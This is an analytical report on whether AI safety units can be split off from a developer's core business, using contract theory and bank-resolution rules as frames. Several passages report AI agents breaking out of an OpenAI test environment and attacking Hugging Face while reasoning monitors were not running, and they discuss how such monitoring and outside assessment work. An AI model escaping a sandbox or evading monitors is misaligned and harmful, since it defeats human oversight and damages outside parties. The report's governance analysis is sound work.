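# Can a safety-critical unit be separated from an AI developer's core business without losing its function?

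## Safety units, product lines and the companies they sit in

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model. It is a committee of the board of a nonprofit, which controls a separate for-profit company that trains and sells the models. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company. He may attend its board meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety and security. The for-profit company must also lend the nonprofit the staff, models and tools it reasonably needs. The committee can therefore refuse a release, but it relies largely on the company that wants the release for information about the model.

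An advanced AI developer's core business trains, deploys and sells its main models. It earns money by releasing them, while much safety work consists of finding reasons to delay release. Regulators, and often the developers themselves, therefore want safety work kept apart from commercial pressure. But that work depends on the core business's models, computing power, staff and information.

In this report, a safety-critical unit is a team, committee, subsidiary or product line whose failure would let someone build a dangerous system, release it or leave it unmonitored. Its function is what it must be able to do. A unit can keep its name, staff and legal form and still lose its function, so the question of moving one away from the core business is harder than an organisation chart suggests.

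### Five kinds of unit

A safety research team looks for ways to make models behave as their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Much of this is unsolved. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The weakest risk treatment measures were those against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot regain control. Their median score was 6%, and companies mostly described open research instead of actual protections. The scores cover only written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The team's function is to produce methods that work on the models the developer is building now. A team that can experiment only on older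 or smaller models has lost that function, even if it keeps publishing papers, because its results may not carry over to the current ones.

A hazard-evaluation team measures whether a new model can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or break into computer networks, before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Team had this job when the legal researcher Caputo described it in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). The team reported to a Safety Advisory Group and could fast-track a report to the group's chair if it found a dangerous capability. Such tests are only as good as their elicitation, the effort to draw out what the model can do. An evaluator who gives up early, or who has only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, will underestimate what a determined attacker could get the model to do. Stelling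 and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its account of elicitation and gave five of the twelve developers 0%. The team loses its function when decision-makers can no longer learn from its results what the model can do, or receive those results only after they have decided.

Live monitoring means watching models while they run, both for customers and inside the company, and blocking or stopping them when something goes wrong. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this function was missing for the evaluations in question. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that the company acknowledged the monitors did not run on them, and that it took a week to realise its own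 models were responsible. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists Control Room, a tool to track and stop AI workloads, among its entries for November 2026.

A release-approval committee decides whether the company may release a model and on what conditions. It needs an approval right, the power to block a specific decision or attach conditions to it. Advice alone is weaker. The Safety Advisory Group that Caputo described made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided what to do, subject to a veto by the board. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison of twelve developers, ten scored at least half marks for written procedures on whether to proceed with a model, though it was often unclear who had the final say. Only one, the Emirati firm G42, had a dedicated risk committee at management level. A release-approval committee loses its function if the leadership can bypass it or, less visibly,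 if nobody brings it the evidence that would make it refuse.

Product lines are an unusual case because they exist to earn money. A product line becomes safety-critical when the product itself is hazardous. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity agents, and in that field the same skills serve defenders and intruders. The function of such a line is to deliver the product to customers with its safeguards working. If another firm bought the line and received the brand and customer contracts, but the seller kept the filters, the usage logs and the supply of updated models, the line could no longer perform that function.

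### Degrees of separation

Separation means placing a unit under a different reporting line, budget, legal entity, owner or organisation from the core. The word on its own says little, since these are very different things to do to a team. In order, from the mildest:

1. Own reporting line. The unit answers to someone other than the managers whose models it checks, for instance directly to the board. Those managers may still control its money.
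2. Own budget. Money reaches the unit without the managers' yearly consent. Caputo proposed that OpenAI set aside a fund for its safety teams that did not depend on the company's growth. His model was the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, which lives on interest from the securities it holds and does not need Congress to vote it money.
3. Own legal entity. The unit becomes a company or nonprofit with its own directors and contracts. If the developer still owns it, the developer usually still chooses the directors.
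4. Own owner. Someone else holds the shares and picks the board. The developer may go on supplying models under a licence, and may decline to renew it.
5. Wholly outside organisation. The unit has no standing place in the developer's structure, and it has its own staff, purposes and usually other clients. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for safety risks, are of this kind.

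Each step toward separation removes one of the core business's means of controlling the unit, but it can also force the unit to negotiate for something it used to get by asking a colleague. The unit may need inputs from elsewhere, including model access, computing power, staff, information, money or authority. If one party controls an input that the other cannot replace, it can apply pressure by threatening to withhold it, which economists call hold-up. For example, a monitoring team that loses access to a model's logs during a contract dispute can no longer monitor the model, even if the contract guarantees the team's independence.

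A unit can also take some of these steps without the others. OpenAI's committee is fairly far down the list because it belongs to a separate legal entity, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. An embedded evaluator is another mixed case, since the evaluator works for an outside body but has lasting, employee-like access inside the developer.

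### The corporate forms

A nonprofit parent is an organisation with a charitable purpose and no shareholders that controls a business. OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. It controls the company through a special class of shares, which carries the sole power to appoint directors and a power to remove them.

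A subsidiary is a company that another organisation controls, usually by holding most of the votes. It is a separate legal person with its own directors, contracts and debts, but the parent chooses the directors. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the money its models would require.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, though they largely decide how to do so. OpenAI's business has been a PBC since October 2025. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General, however, the directors may consider only the company's mission in safety and security matters, not shareholders' financial interests.

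In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for other people's benefit or for a stated purpose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust above its public benefit corporation. The trust's members have no financial interest in the company. Caputo (2024) described the trust's powers as growing in stages.

None of these forms produces money, and a structure that looks secure on paper can come under strain when it needs funding. By 2024 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI's subsidiary without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. Investors who contributed $6.6 billion late that year gained influence through a term that would convert their funding to debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. This sequence does not prove that the investors forced the change, but the nonprofit had full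 formal control of a business whose main input was capital from people who wanted a different structure.

### Two opposed worries

People who want safety units further from the core fear that commercial interests will overrule the units or deny them resources. In the arrangement Caputo described in 2024, OpenAI's chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group, its members had no protection against removal, and the board relied on that group and the team beneath it for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left in the eleven months after the company replaced its board. Most developers also lack officers whose job is to push back. In Stelling and colleagues' comparison, the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. California sued OpenAI over the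 Hugging Face attack in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but no court has ruled on that allegation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and advised that there was no need to stop it. That advice could have come from commercial pressure or from an honest misjudgement by people who had never seen anything like it.

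The opposite fear is that a unit outside the company will lack the access, knowledge and speed to do its job. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The outside researchers who investigated it afterwards had six days on site, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would admit staff from four outside organisations as assessors, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees are the people who tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI answered that no standards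 yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Better terms would improve outsiders' access but do less for their knowledge, since someone who works with a training system every day will notice oddities that a visitor has no reason to ask about.

### Why independent and separable are different things

Both worries tend to lead to calls for "independent" safety work, a term that conflates independence with separability. A unit is independent to the extent that the core business cannot steer its conclusions by appointing, paying, instructing or dismissing its members. It is separable if it still performs its function after a specified kind of separation.

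Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors, is fairly independent of OpenAI but not separable from it. OpenAI does not run Apollo, and under terms that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Yet Apollo's task is to assess whether OpenAI's models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against OpenAI, and it cannot do that without the company's models, training records and researchers. Even Apollo's independence is contested. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company compromises its assessors' independence when it chooses which staff they may speak to. The objection has some force, because an assessor might soften a finding to be sure of being let in again.

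A unit can be separable without being independent. Suppose a team inside a developer tests commercially available models for dangerous knowledge, using the same paid interface as any customer. The chief executive hires the team, sets its budget and can suppress its reports, so it has practically no independence. But if the developer transferred it to a university, the team could continue the same tests almost immediately, because the only input it can't do without is access that anyone can buy.

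The two defects need different remedies. The team in the university example needed protection from its chief executive, and a separate owner provides that. Apollo already has a separate owner but lacks a secure claim on things only OpenAI can supply. California's memorandum is meant to give OpenAI's nonprofit such a claim. The PBC must provide staff, models and research free of charge, and if the two sides cannot agree on how much the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

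## How to test whether a unit can stand alone

Most safety-critical units fall somewhere between Apollo and the team that could move to a university. Finding out where a unit falls requires examining its inputs one by one, preferably before anyone signs a contract or sets up a new company.

### The input test

The test should start by stating the unit's function, with a deadline if time matters. "Measuring whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and reporting the result to the people who decide on its release before they decide" is specific enough to test because anyone can check afterwards whether the unit did it, while "making AI safe" is too vague.

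The next step is to list exactly what the function needs from outside the unit. "Model access" is too vague, because it could mean typing questions into the finished product, running a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, or holding a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If an evaluator needs the version without refusal training, access to the finished product doesn't meet that need.

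Testing whether a unit can stand alone involves identifying who controls each input, meaning who can stop its supply. This may not be the owner on paper. Suppose a unit controls a large computing budget, but the developer allows its unreleased models to run only on the developer's own machines. The developer still controls the unit's computing power for those models.

The next step is to ask whether the unit could buy the input from other sellers, make it itself, or secure the existing supply with a contract. A market with several sellers offers the most protection, because the unit can switch if it quarrels with one of them. Making the input removes the need for a supplier but may take years. With a contract, the unit still depends on the same supplier, though the supplier has promised to keep providing the input. Any replacement must also arrive before the release decision to be useful.

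The final test is whether the unit would keep its model access during a dispute with the developer. Two contracts can promise the same access and work the same way in ordinary times, yet one may let the developer suspend access until an arbitrator has ruled, while the other requires the developer to keep supplying it until then.

A unit passes the test if every essential input would still arrive in time, even during a dispute with the core business. The answer has to specify the kind of separation, because a team keeps its building passes and logins if it gets its own reporting line but may lose them on the day it is sold to a new owner.

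Larkfield, an imaginary AI developer, wants to move its hazard-evaluation team into a new nonprofit with its own directors, and will pay the nonprofit's first ten years of costs in advance.

| Input | Who controls it after the move | Replacement, and how fast | In a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Larkfield | None | Larkfield can refuse, delay or send a weaker version |
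| Training records and people who can explain them | Larkfield | Former employees could help a little, within weeks | Larkfield can limit what its staff answer |
| Computing power | The nonprofit, if it rents machines | Other cloud companies, within days | Rented machines keep running, but only Larkfield can let its model onto them |
| Evaluators | The nonprofit | New hires, within months | They stay unless Larkfield hires them back |
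| Money | The nonprofit | Other donors, within months | Ten years' costs are already in the bank |
| Authority to delay a release | Larkfield's board, under a contract | A new law, within years | The contract decides, if it covers the case |

The nonprofit can't perform its function without the unreleased model, which only Larkfield supplies. It has money, staff and a choice of cloud companies, but its computing power also depends on Larkfield, because rented machines are of no use until Larkfield allows the model onto them. A list of inputs should therefore record which ones are useless without another.

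### Strong links and weak ones

Nearly every department needs something from the rest of its organisation, so a test of whether a unit can stand alone has to set a limit on how much dependence is acceptable. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) offers a way to think about that limit. It calls a system nearly decomposable when the links between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the links inside each part.

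His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

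Simon described this with a table of coefficients, r_ij, each the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The coefficients are large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Listing the cubicles room by room puts the large coefficients in square blocks along the diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is below some small value ε. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. For example, a room's temperature eventually depends on the average temperature next door, not on that of any particular cubicle there.

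Simon thought that departmental boundaries work much like the walls between rooms, since people mostly deal with a few superiors, subordinates and close colleagues. A safety research team that runs its own experiments and receives a new model every few months may fit this picture fairly well. But a monitoring team that reads the core business's logs every minute works more like part of the core, even if the organisation chart shows it as a separate unit.

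If a team takes a copy of the company's latest model when it leaves and keeps publishing for six months, this shows only that it can stand alone in the short run. The longer the team is away, the more outdated its copy becomes and the less its members know about how the company trains the next model.

Simon's idea could mislead here in two ways. First, he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. An AI developer's main model is plausibly a similar exception, because departments that never speak to one another may all rely on it. Second, how often two groups interact is a poor guide to how much one needs the other. A release-approval committee might receive evidence from the core business only four times a year, but without that evidence it would have no basis for its decisions.

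*Simon on complexity* (*Understanding Society*, 2013) makes the broader criticism that Simon's account is significantly incomplete compared with later work on complex adaptive systems. The most relevant gap for safety units is that people, unlike walls, respond to what happens around them. A developer can become slower to answer a unit's questions once the unit starts to cause trouble.

### Does separation on paper change anything?

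The possibility of such a response leads to a general argument against separability:

1. A safety-critical function needs inputs from outside the unit.
2. Only the core business can supply some of those inputs.
3. Whoever controls an input that nobody else can replace can disable the function.
4. So giving the unit a new reporting line, legal entity or owner changes little, because the core can still disable it.

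Safety-critical functions need inputs, but how many they need depends partly on how they are designed. A team that tests released products needs far fewer than one that tests models in training. A developer could narrow a unit's function until the unit became separable, but then nobody would be doing the work it had dropped.

Fewer inputs than one might expect can come only from the core. Given time, a unit can usually find money, computing power and general technical staff elsewhere, but it cannot find another supplier of an unreleased model or the records of its training. Even this monopoly is sometimes temporary, because outsiders can test a model as customers once the developer sells access to it, although by then the results can no longer inform the decision to release it. The developer could also deposit a copy of each new model with the unit or a neutral party before any dispute arose.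 The core would then no longer control that input, but there would be one more place from which the model could be stolen.

The property-rights theory of the firm helps explain why control of an input matters so much. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, started from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Any rights over an asset that the contract doesn't specify, which they called residual rights of control, belong to the asset's owner. Suppose a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then finds that it could sell more. If the contract doesn't provide for another print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

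*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) defines ownership solely as the power to exclude others from an asset. In its example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that a wealthy customer would value at 240. The skill is useless anywhere else, and the parties can't settle the price in advance. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. An equal split gives him a third of 240, or 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, because other skippers are available. He gets half of 240, or 120, so learning is worthwhile.

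Hold-up can weaken a unit even if the developer never refuses it access. In this story, the prospect of having to bargain over access to the yacht is enough to stop the chef from learning, though nobody refuses anyone access. Similarly, an outside evaluation team might decline to spend a year building tools for one developer's models if it had to renegotiate access for every release.

Hart and Moore then suppose that the skipper can also invest 100 to add another 240, perhaps by learning the history of the local islands. In that case, both will invest only if the customer owns the yacht. Ownership should go to the person nobody can do without, even if that person invests nothing. They also consider giving the galley to one owner and the hull to another, when neither piece is useful alone and other customers could use the yacht. If the customer can make his own investment worth 240, he must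 reach agreement with both owners and keeps 80, whereas with a single owner he keeps 120. Hart and Moore conclude that one owner should hold highly complementary assets.

Hart and Moore's analysis provides a serious argument for integration, because a model and the tools for testing it are strongly complementary, and everyone who works on a developer's models needs the developer. But Hart and Moore asked which arrangement produces the most value for the parties to the bargain. When a developer releases a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people outside that bargain, so an arrangement that encourages all the parties to invest may still be bad for the public.

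Grossman and Hart also assumed that the parties can renegotiate freely once they know what has happened, and will then reach an efficient deal. The printer will print the extra copies, and ownership affects only how much he is paid for them. A safety unit has less that it can properly trade. If it needs a model and the developer wants a favourable report, the unit must not offer the report in exchange for the model. But Hart and Moore expect people to act partly in the interest of whoever controls the assets they will need later, and that applies to outside evaluators as well as to employees.

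The evidence for the theory is less direct than its popularity might suggest. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, Antràs reviews its use in international trade and describes the empirical work there as suggestive. The theory also doesn't always favour bringing assets together. In *Theory of firm scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) mention later models in which taking assets away from someone improves their incentives, for example by discouraging them from trying to grab a larger share.

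### Can a contract secure the input?

The most natural reply to the argument is that a developer can't simply withhold an input that an enforceable contract requires it to supply. Firms often rely on suppliers they don't own. A contract could require Larkfield to hand over every new model, without safeguards, 25 working days before release, along with a stated amount of computing power and a named engineer to answer questions. If Larkfield refused, it would be in breach of contract.

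This reply works well for inputs that both sides can describe in advance. It works less well when the technology changes, for the reason the publisher discovered. A contract about access to a chatbot might not cover the software that lets a later model act for days on its own, and the danger may lie in that software. Legal remedies may also come too late, because a court may award damages a year after the unit needed the model for testing before its release.

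A better contract would deal with the missing provisions. It could let the unit decide what it reasonably needs and require the developer to supply it before disputing the request, which is roughly how OpenAI's services agreement with its nonprofit is supposed to work. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the unit would acquire some of the residual rights without buying the company. Developers may resist this, since a right to ask for anything reasonable is expensive to grant, and a cautious unit might ask for a great deal.

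Access to information is harder for a separate unit to secure than access to machines. Grossman and Hart assume that bringing two firms under one owner gives the owner no new information, because a contract with a separate company could allow any audit that an owner could conduct of a subsidiary. In a footnote, they allow that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, one that stays with the owner unless a contract assigns it, in which case an outside unit can see only what its contract lists.

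Another reply is that the core gains little from disabling a unit if doing so also stops the core from getting what it wants. Suppose Larkfield may release a model only after the nonprofit has tested and approved it. If Larkfield withholds the model from the nonprofit, it gets no approval and cannot release it. Now suppose Larkfield may release the model unless the nonprofit objects within 25 days. If Larkfield withholds the model, the nonprofit has no grounds to object, and the release goes ahead. The inputs and their owner are the same in both cases, but the rule for what happens if the nonprofit does not respond is different. A developer can set that rule without changing anyone's employer. The protection from an approval requirement depends on someone enforcing it. If Larkfield's board can waive the requirement whenever a competitor releases something, the nonprofit has much less bargaining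 power.

Separation can also reduce a unit's dependence on the core business, even when the core keeps an irreplaceable input. An internal team depends on its employer for nearly everything, including its members' jobs. The employer can promise not to interfere, but Grossman and Hart explain why such a promise is hard to make enforceable: the owner keeps residual rights, which are all the powers the contract doesn't list. A nonprofit with its own staff and ten years of funding depends on the core for much less, perhaps only for the model and its records. Losing those could still prevent it from doing its job. The argument against separability therefore succeeds, and a new legal entity does very little, when the core controls an irreplaceable input, no contract keeps that input available during a dispute, and the core can go ahead without the unit.

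### What reliability figures leave out

Turning the list of inputs into a single figure requires an assumption about how their failures are related. Suppose Larkfield's nonprofit needs five inputs for each evaluation and receives each of them 95% of the time. If failures are independent, meaning that losing one input makes losing another no more likely, the chance of having all five is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. Nearly one evaluation in four would lack at least one input, although each supply looks reliable on its own.

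The calculation shows why a function with many inputs is fragile, but it assumes that the inputs fail independently, as they would if they came from five unrelated suppliers whose failures were accidents, such as a broken machine or a sick engineer. That assumption is wrong if Larkfield controls all five inputs and withholds them when the two organisations are in conflict, because the inputs then disappear together.

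Suppose there is a conflict over one release in twenty, and Larkfield withholds all five inputs for that release but supplies them for the other nineteen. Each input still arrives 95% of the time, and all five are now available together 95% of the time, which looks much better than the 77% expected if they failed independently. But the nonprofit can't evaluate any of the disputed releases. If conflicts arise because a model looks dangerous, the unit fails when it is needed. Anyone judging such a unit should therefore ask how often its inputs arrived when it was about to say no to a release, not how often they arrived on average.

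The value of a backup also depends on whether failures are independent. If they are, adding a second 95% reliable supplier for one of the five inputs raises the chance of having that input to 99.75% and the chance of having all five to about 81%. If Larkfield controls the other four and withholds them together in a conflict, the extra supplier makes no difference. The nonprofit needs protection for every essential input that Larkfield could withhold as leverage.

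Delaying access can have the same effect as refusing it. Suppose an evaluation needs 20 working days and the model arrives 25 working days before the planned release. If the parties take seven of those days to agree on the terms of access, only 18 remain, two fewer than the evaluation needs. The evaluators must then drop some tests, report after the decision, or persuade someone to postpone the release.

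This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. Larkfield's lawyers may have a reasonable worry about confidentiality and may take only a week to resolve it. But if the release date is fixed, the delay takes time from the nonprofit's evaluation without holding up Larkfield's release. If the release has to wait for the evaluation, those two missing days delay Larkfield instead, and its lawyers will probably work faster. A standing agreement on access would avoid the negotiation. An early copy of the model would also help, provided the evaluators could later check that the final version had not changed in ways that mattered.

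### How bank supervisors handle the same problem

Bank supervisors have worked on a version of this question since the 2008 financial crisis. When a large bank fails, the authorities may put it through resolution, a procedure that keeps its essential services going while they restructure the bank, sell parts of it or wind it down. The parts often share computer systems, staff and contracts, so the authorities can legally separate a deposit-taking business from a trading business and find that neither can process payments.

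The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its guidance does not bind them. Its *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013) distinguishes between critical functions and critical shared services. A function is critical if a bank performs it for outsiders and its sudden loss would be likely to do them material harm, spread trouble to others or damage general confidence. A shared service is critical if an internal unit or outside firm performs it for parts of the banking group and a critical function would collapse or run into serious difficulty without it.

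Supervisors identify a bank's critical functions in three steps. They assess what would happen if a function suddenly stopped, whether other providers could take it over, and how much the particular bank matters to its supply. They also consider how long a replacement would take, what switching would cost and how much a new provider would need to know about the customer. For each shared service, they ask how badly and how quickly its loss would affect a critical function. The Financial Stability Board does not count building management as critical if a bank can easily hire another firm to do it, even though the bank can't operate without it.

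The answers can differ within a single line of business. When one bank fails, other banks can usually accept new deposits, so that service is fairly easy to replace. But customers urgently need access to the money already in their current accounts to make payments. AI safety work would probably divide similarly, since some research could be paused for a month while live monitoring could not stop for even an hour.

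Operational continuity is the requirement that critical shared services keep running when a group fails or breaks up. In the Financial Stability Board's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024), which adds a note on digital services to guidance from 2016, banks may choose among three ways of providing them:

- A division of a regulated bank can provide the services. The authorities have power over it, but its staff, systems and intellectual property may be hard to disentangle from the rest of the group.
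- A separate service company within the group can own the equipment and employ the people. This makes it clearer who supplies what to whom, though the company needs money of its own, and the authorities may have no power over it if it is unregulated or abroad.
- An outside supplier can provide the services under contract. It has other clients and so may survive the bank's failure, but the authorities may be unable to stop it from changing the terms or leaving.

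The Financial Stability Board focuses on what would make each of the three work and does not prefer any of them. A supplier should not be able to end a contract or change its price merely because the bank has entered resolution, as long as the bank keeps paying. Services should continue for a reasonable period after the group sells one of its parts. The supplier needs enough money to keep going, rights to the equipment it uses, and managers who are not part of a business about to close. Banks should know which staff are essential, plan how to keep them, and maintain an up-to-date map of which services support which functions. Authorities should also have the power to require other companies in the same group and country to keep supplying a failing bank.

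Such arrangements are hard to build, even when supervisors press for them. The first round of international assessments found that inadequate arrangements impeded orderly resolution at many of the largest banks. According to the 2024 note, banks increasingly depend on a few technology suppliers, which can make it hard to negotiate terms or switch. The note also describes some services as difficult to replace quickly at an acceptable cost or risk.

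### The British ring-fence

Britain went further and required its largest banks to separate some activities before any failure. HM Treasury's *Banking reforms to boost investment by billions for British businesses* explains that these banks must keep core retail services, such as deposits and lending for households and small businesses, apart from riskier investment and trading activities. The separation is meant to let depositors keep using banking services when a shock hits the rest of the group. The regime's primary size threshold is £35 billion, which the government plans to review every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT policy paper safeguarding stability enabling growth the ring fencing review* (2026).

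The ring-fenced bank must therefore be able to keep serving its customers if the investment bank gets into trouble. It does not have to write its own software or run its own data centres, but the rules limit how it can share such services with the rest of its group. They probably do not ban sharing essential back-office functions outright, since the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, speaks of giving firms more flexibility in how they share services. *UK banks gain more lending flexibility under revised ring-fencing regime*, an article in the trade publication MPA, does describe sharing these functions across the fence as prohibited.

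The government is now loosening the regime. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth*, published in May 2026, concluded that ring-fencing still supports financial stability but could be more flexible. Mondaq's *Mansion House 2026 Speech* (2026) describes one proposed change, a growth allowance that would let ring-fenced banks carry out otherwise prohibited activities up to 10% of their credit-risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier loans more heavily. Other proposals would widen the range of products these banks can sell and clients they can deal with, but retail banks would remain ring-fenced.

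The change may be greater for shared services. The PRA consulted on its proposals until 14 October 2026. According to PwC (2026), they would remove the rules on shared services, so that banks would rely on the general requirements for operational continuity, resilience and outsourcing. Retail Banker International's *UK ring-fencing rule review* reports that the PRA believes this can be safe because wider regulation, including the regime for resolving failed banks, has developed since ring-fencing began. A&O Shearman's *UK Ring-fencing Reform* (2026) goes further and argues that later rules on capital and resolution have largely achieved the purpose of ring-fencing. Banks have an interest in cheaper arrangements, and NatWest and Santander both welcomed the government's plans, according to LBC's *Treasury launches reforms to ease ring-fencing rules on banks*.

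The British proposals imply that a critical business can safely share computer systems with a riskier one if supervisors as well as contracts will keep those systems running. The PRA is proposing to relax the separation after building the powers that might replace it. An AI developer that let its safety unit rely on shared systems before anyone had such powers would reverse that order.

### What an AI developer could borrow

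Much of the banks' method would work for an AI developer with little change. The developer could map which services each safety function depends on, rank them by how quickly their loss would matter, and name the staff it could not replace in time. It could also adapt the banks' contract terms. Just as a bank's supplier should not change its terms because the bank has entered resolution, a developer could promise not to change a safety unit's terms because the unit has objected to a release. The comparison is close for computing power, storage, log access and software support, which are ordinary services that a contract can describe.

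The comparison is weaker for services that depend on judgement. The Financial Stability Board limits its arrangements mainly to transactional services, such as information technology, and considers them unsuitable for services that involve taking risks or making strategic judgements, including parts of risk management. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is such a judgement. Hazard evaluation also involves judgement, since someone must decide which dangers to look for and when to stop looking. A contract to keep the evaluators' machines running does not ensure that the evaluators have the knowledge or courage to say that a model is dangerous.

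Guaranteed payment also does less to protect an AI safety unit than to protect a bank. The Financial Stability Board says the risk that an outside supplier will abandon a failing bank may be low if the supplier is confident of being paid. Larkfield could be certain of payment and still prefer that nobody test its model, because a bad result might cost it far more than the fee. Bank continuity rules mainly address suppliers' worries about payment, but an AI safety unit also faces the risk that a supplier will withdraw because it fears the unit's findings.

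A resolution authority can take charge of a failing bank and require its affiliates to continue their services. No similar body steps in during an ordinary dispute at an AI developer, so Larkfield's managers would remain in charge throughout. California's memorandum gives OpenAI's nonprofit a right to resources that it can invoke even when the company is healthy. This is closer to what a safety unit needs, but it covers only one developer. A ring-fenced bank also has its own customers and income, which can support it when the rest of the group is in trouble. Most safety units earn nothing and have no purpose apart from the models they monitor.

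The bank rules would fit best if an AI developer ran out of money. Its models might still be running for thousands of customers while creditors argued over the company, and someone would have to keep monitoring the models. The cloud supplier would want to be paid, the monitoring staff would be looking for other jobs, and a buyer might want the models without the team that monitors them. Bank supervisors already have contract terms, retention plans and cash reserves for these problems.

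## Attempts to separate product lines and subsidiaries

No authority requires AI developers to do the planning that bank supervisors require of banks, so the best evidence on whether parts of these companies can stand alone comes from attempts to separate them. OpenAI considered spinning off two product lines, the United States government asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind spent years asking Google for legal autonomy. All three attempts failed, but for different reasons.

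### OpenAI's robotics and hardware divisions

In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed turning the company's robotics and consumer hardware divisions into two new companies, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026), which relays the Journal's report, the new companies could have raised money from outside investors and operated more independently. The model was Alphabet, Google's parent company, which keeps its search business apart from ventures such as the self-driving car company Waymo.

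Both divisions were expensive. City AM's *OpenAI listing plans hit as Altman scraps robotics spin-off idea* describes a laboratory where about 100 staff train humanoid robots to fold laundry and prepare food, and a $6.5 billion purchase of the designer Jony Ive's start-up. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and the spin-off would have kept the two divisions' costs out of its core finances.

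OpenAI evaluated the plan itself, reportedly on accounting grounds. It concluded that it might have to consolidate the new companies, so their finances would still appear in its own accounts. City AM describes this as removing the key benefit of a breakup, but GMT8 Press' *OpenAI once discussed splitting the robot and hardware business divisions* (2026) gives it as only part of the reason for shelving the plan. OpenAI could still return to the idea, according to *OpenAI mothballed plans to spin out hardware and robotics divisions*. The reported reasoning does not cover whether the robots could work without OpenAI's models or the devices without its engineers.

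### When accounting rules force consolidation

A company that consolidates another adds all of the other's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own. If OpenAI kept 80% of a robotics company that lost $500 million in a year, OpenAI's accounts would include the whole loss, with a line attributing $100 million of it to the other shareholders. If OpenAI kept only 30% and did not control the company, it would normally report only its $150 million share of the loss, as a single item.

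Under American accounting rules, a company usually consolidates another because it controls it through votes. With few exceptions, a company must consolidate any other company in which it holds more than half the voting shares.

Votes do not always show who controls a company, so accountants apply another test to variable interest entities. American rule-makers introduced it after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships. A variable interest is a stake whose value depends on how the company performs, such as shares, some loans or a guarantee of its debts. The test typically applies when a company's shareholders have not put in enough money to keep it going without further support, or when they lack the usual power to direct it. A business must then consolidate the company, however few votes it holds, if it both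 has the power to direct the activities that most affect the company's economic results and stands to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant to the company.

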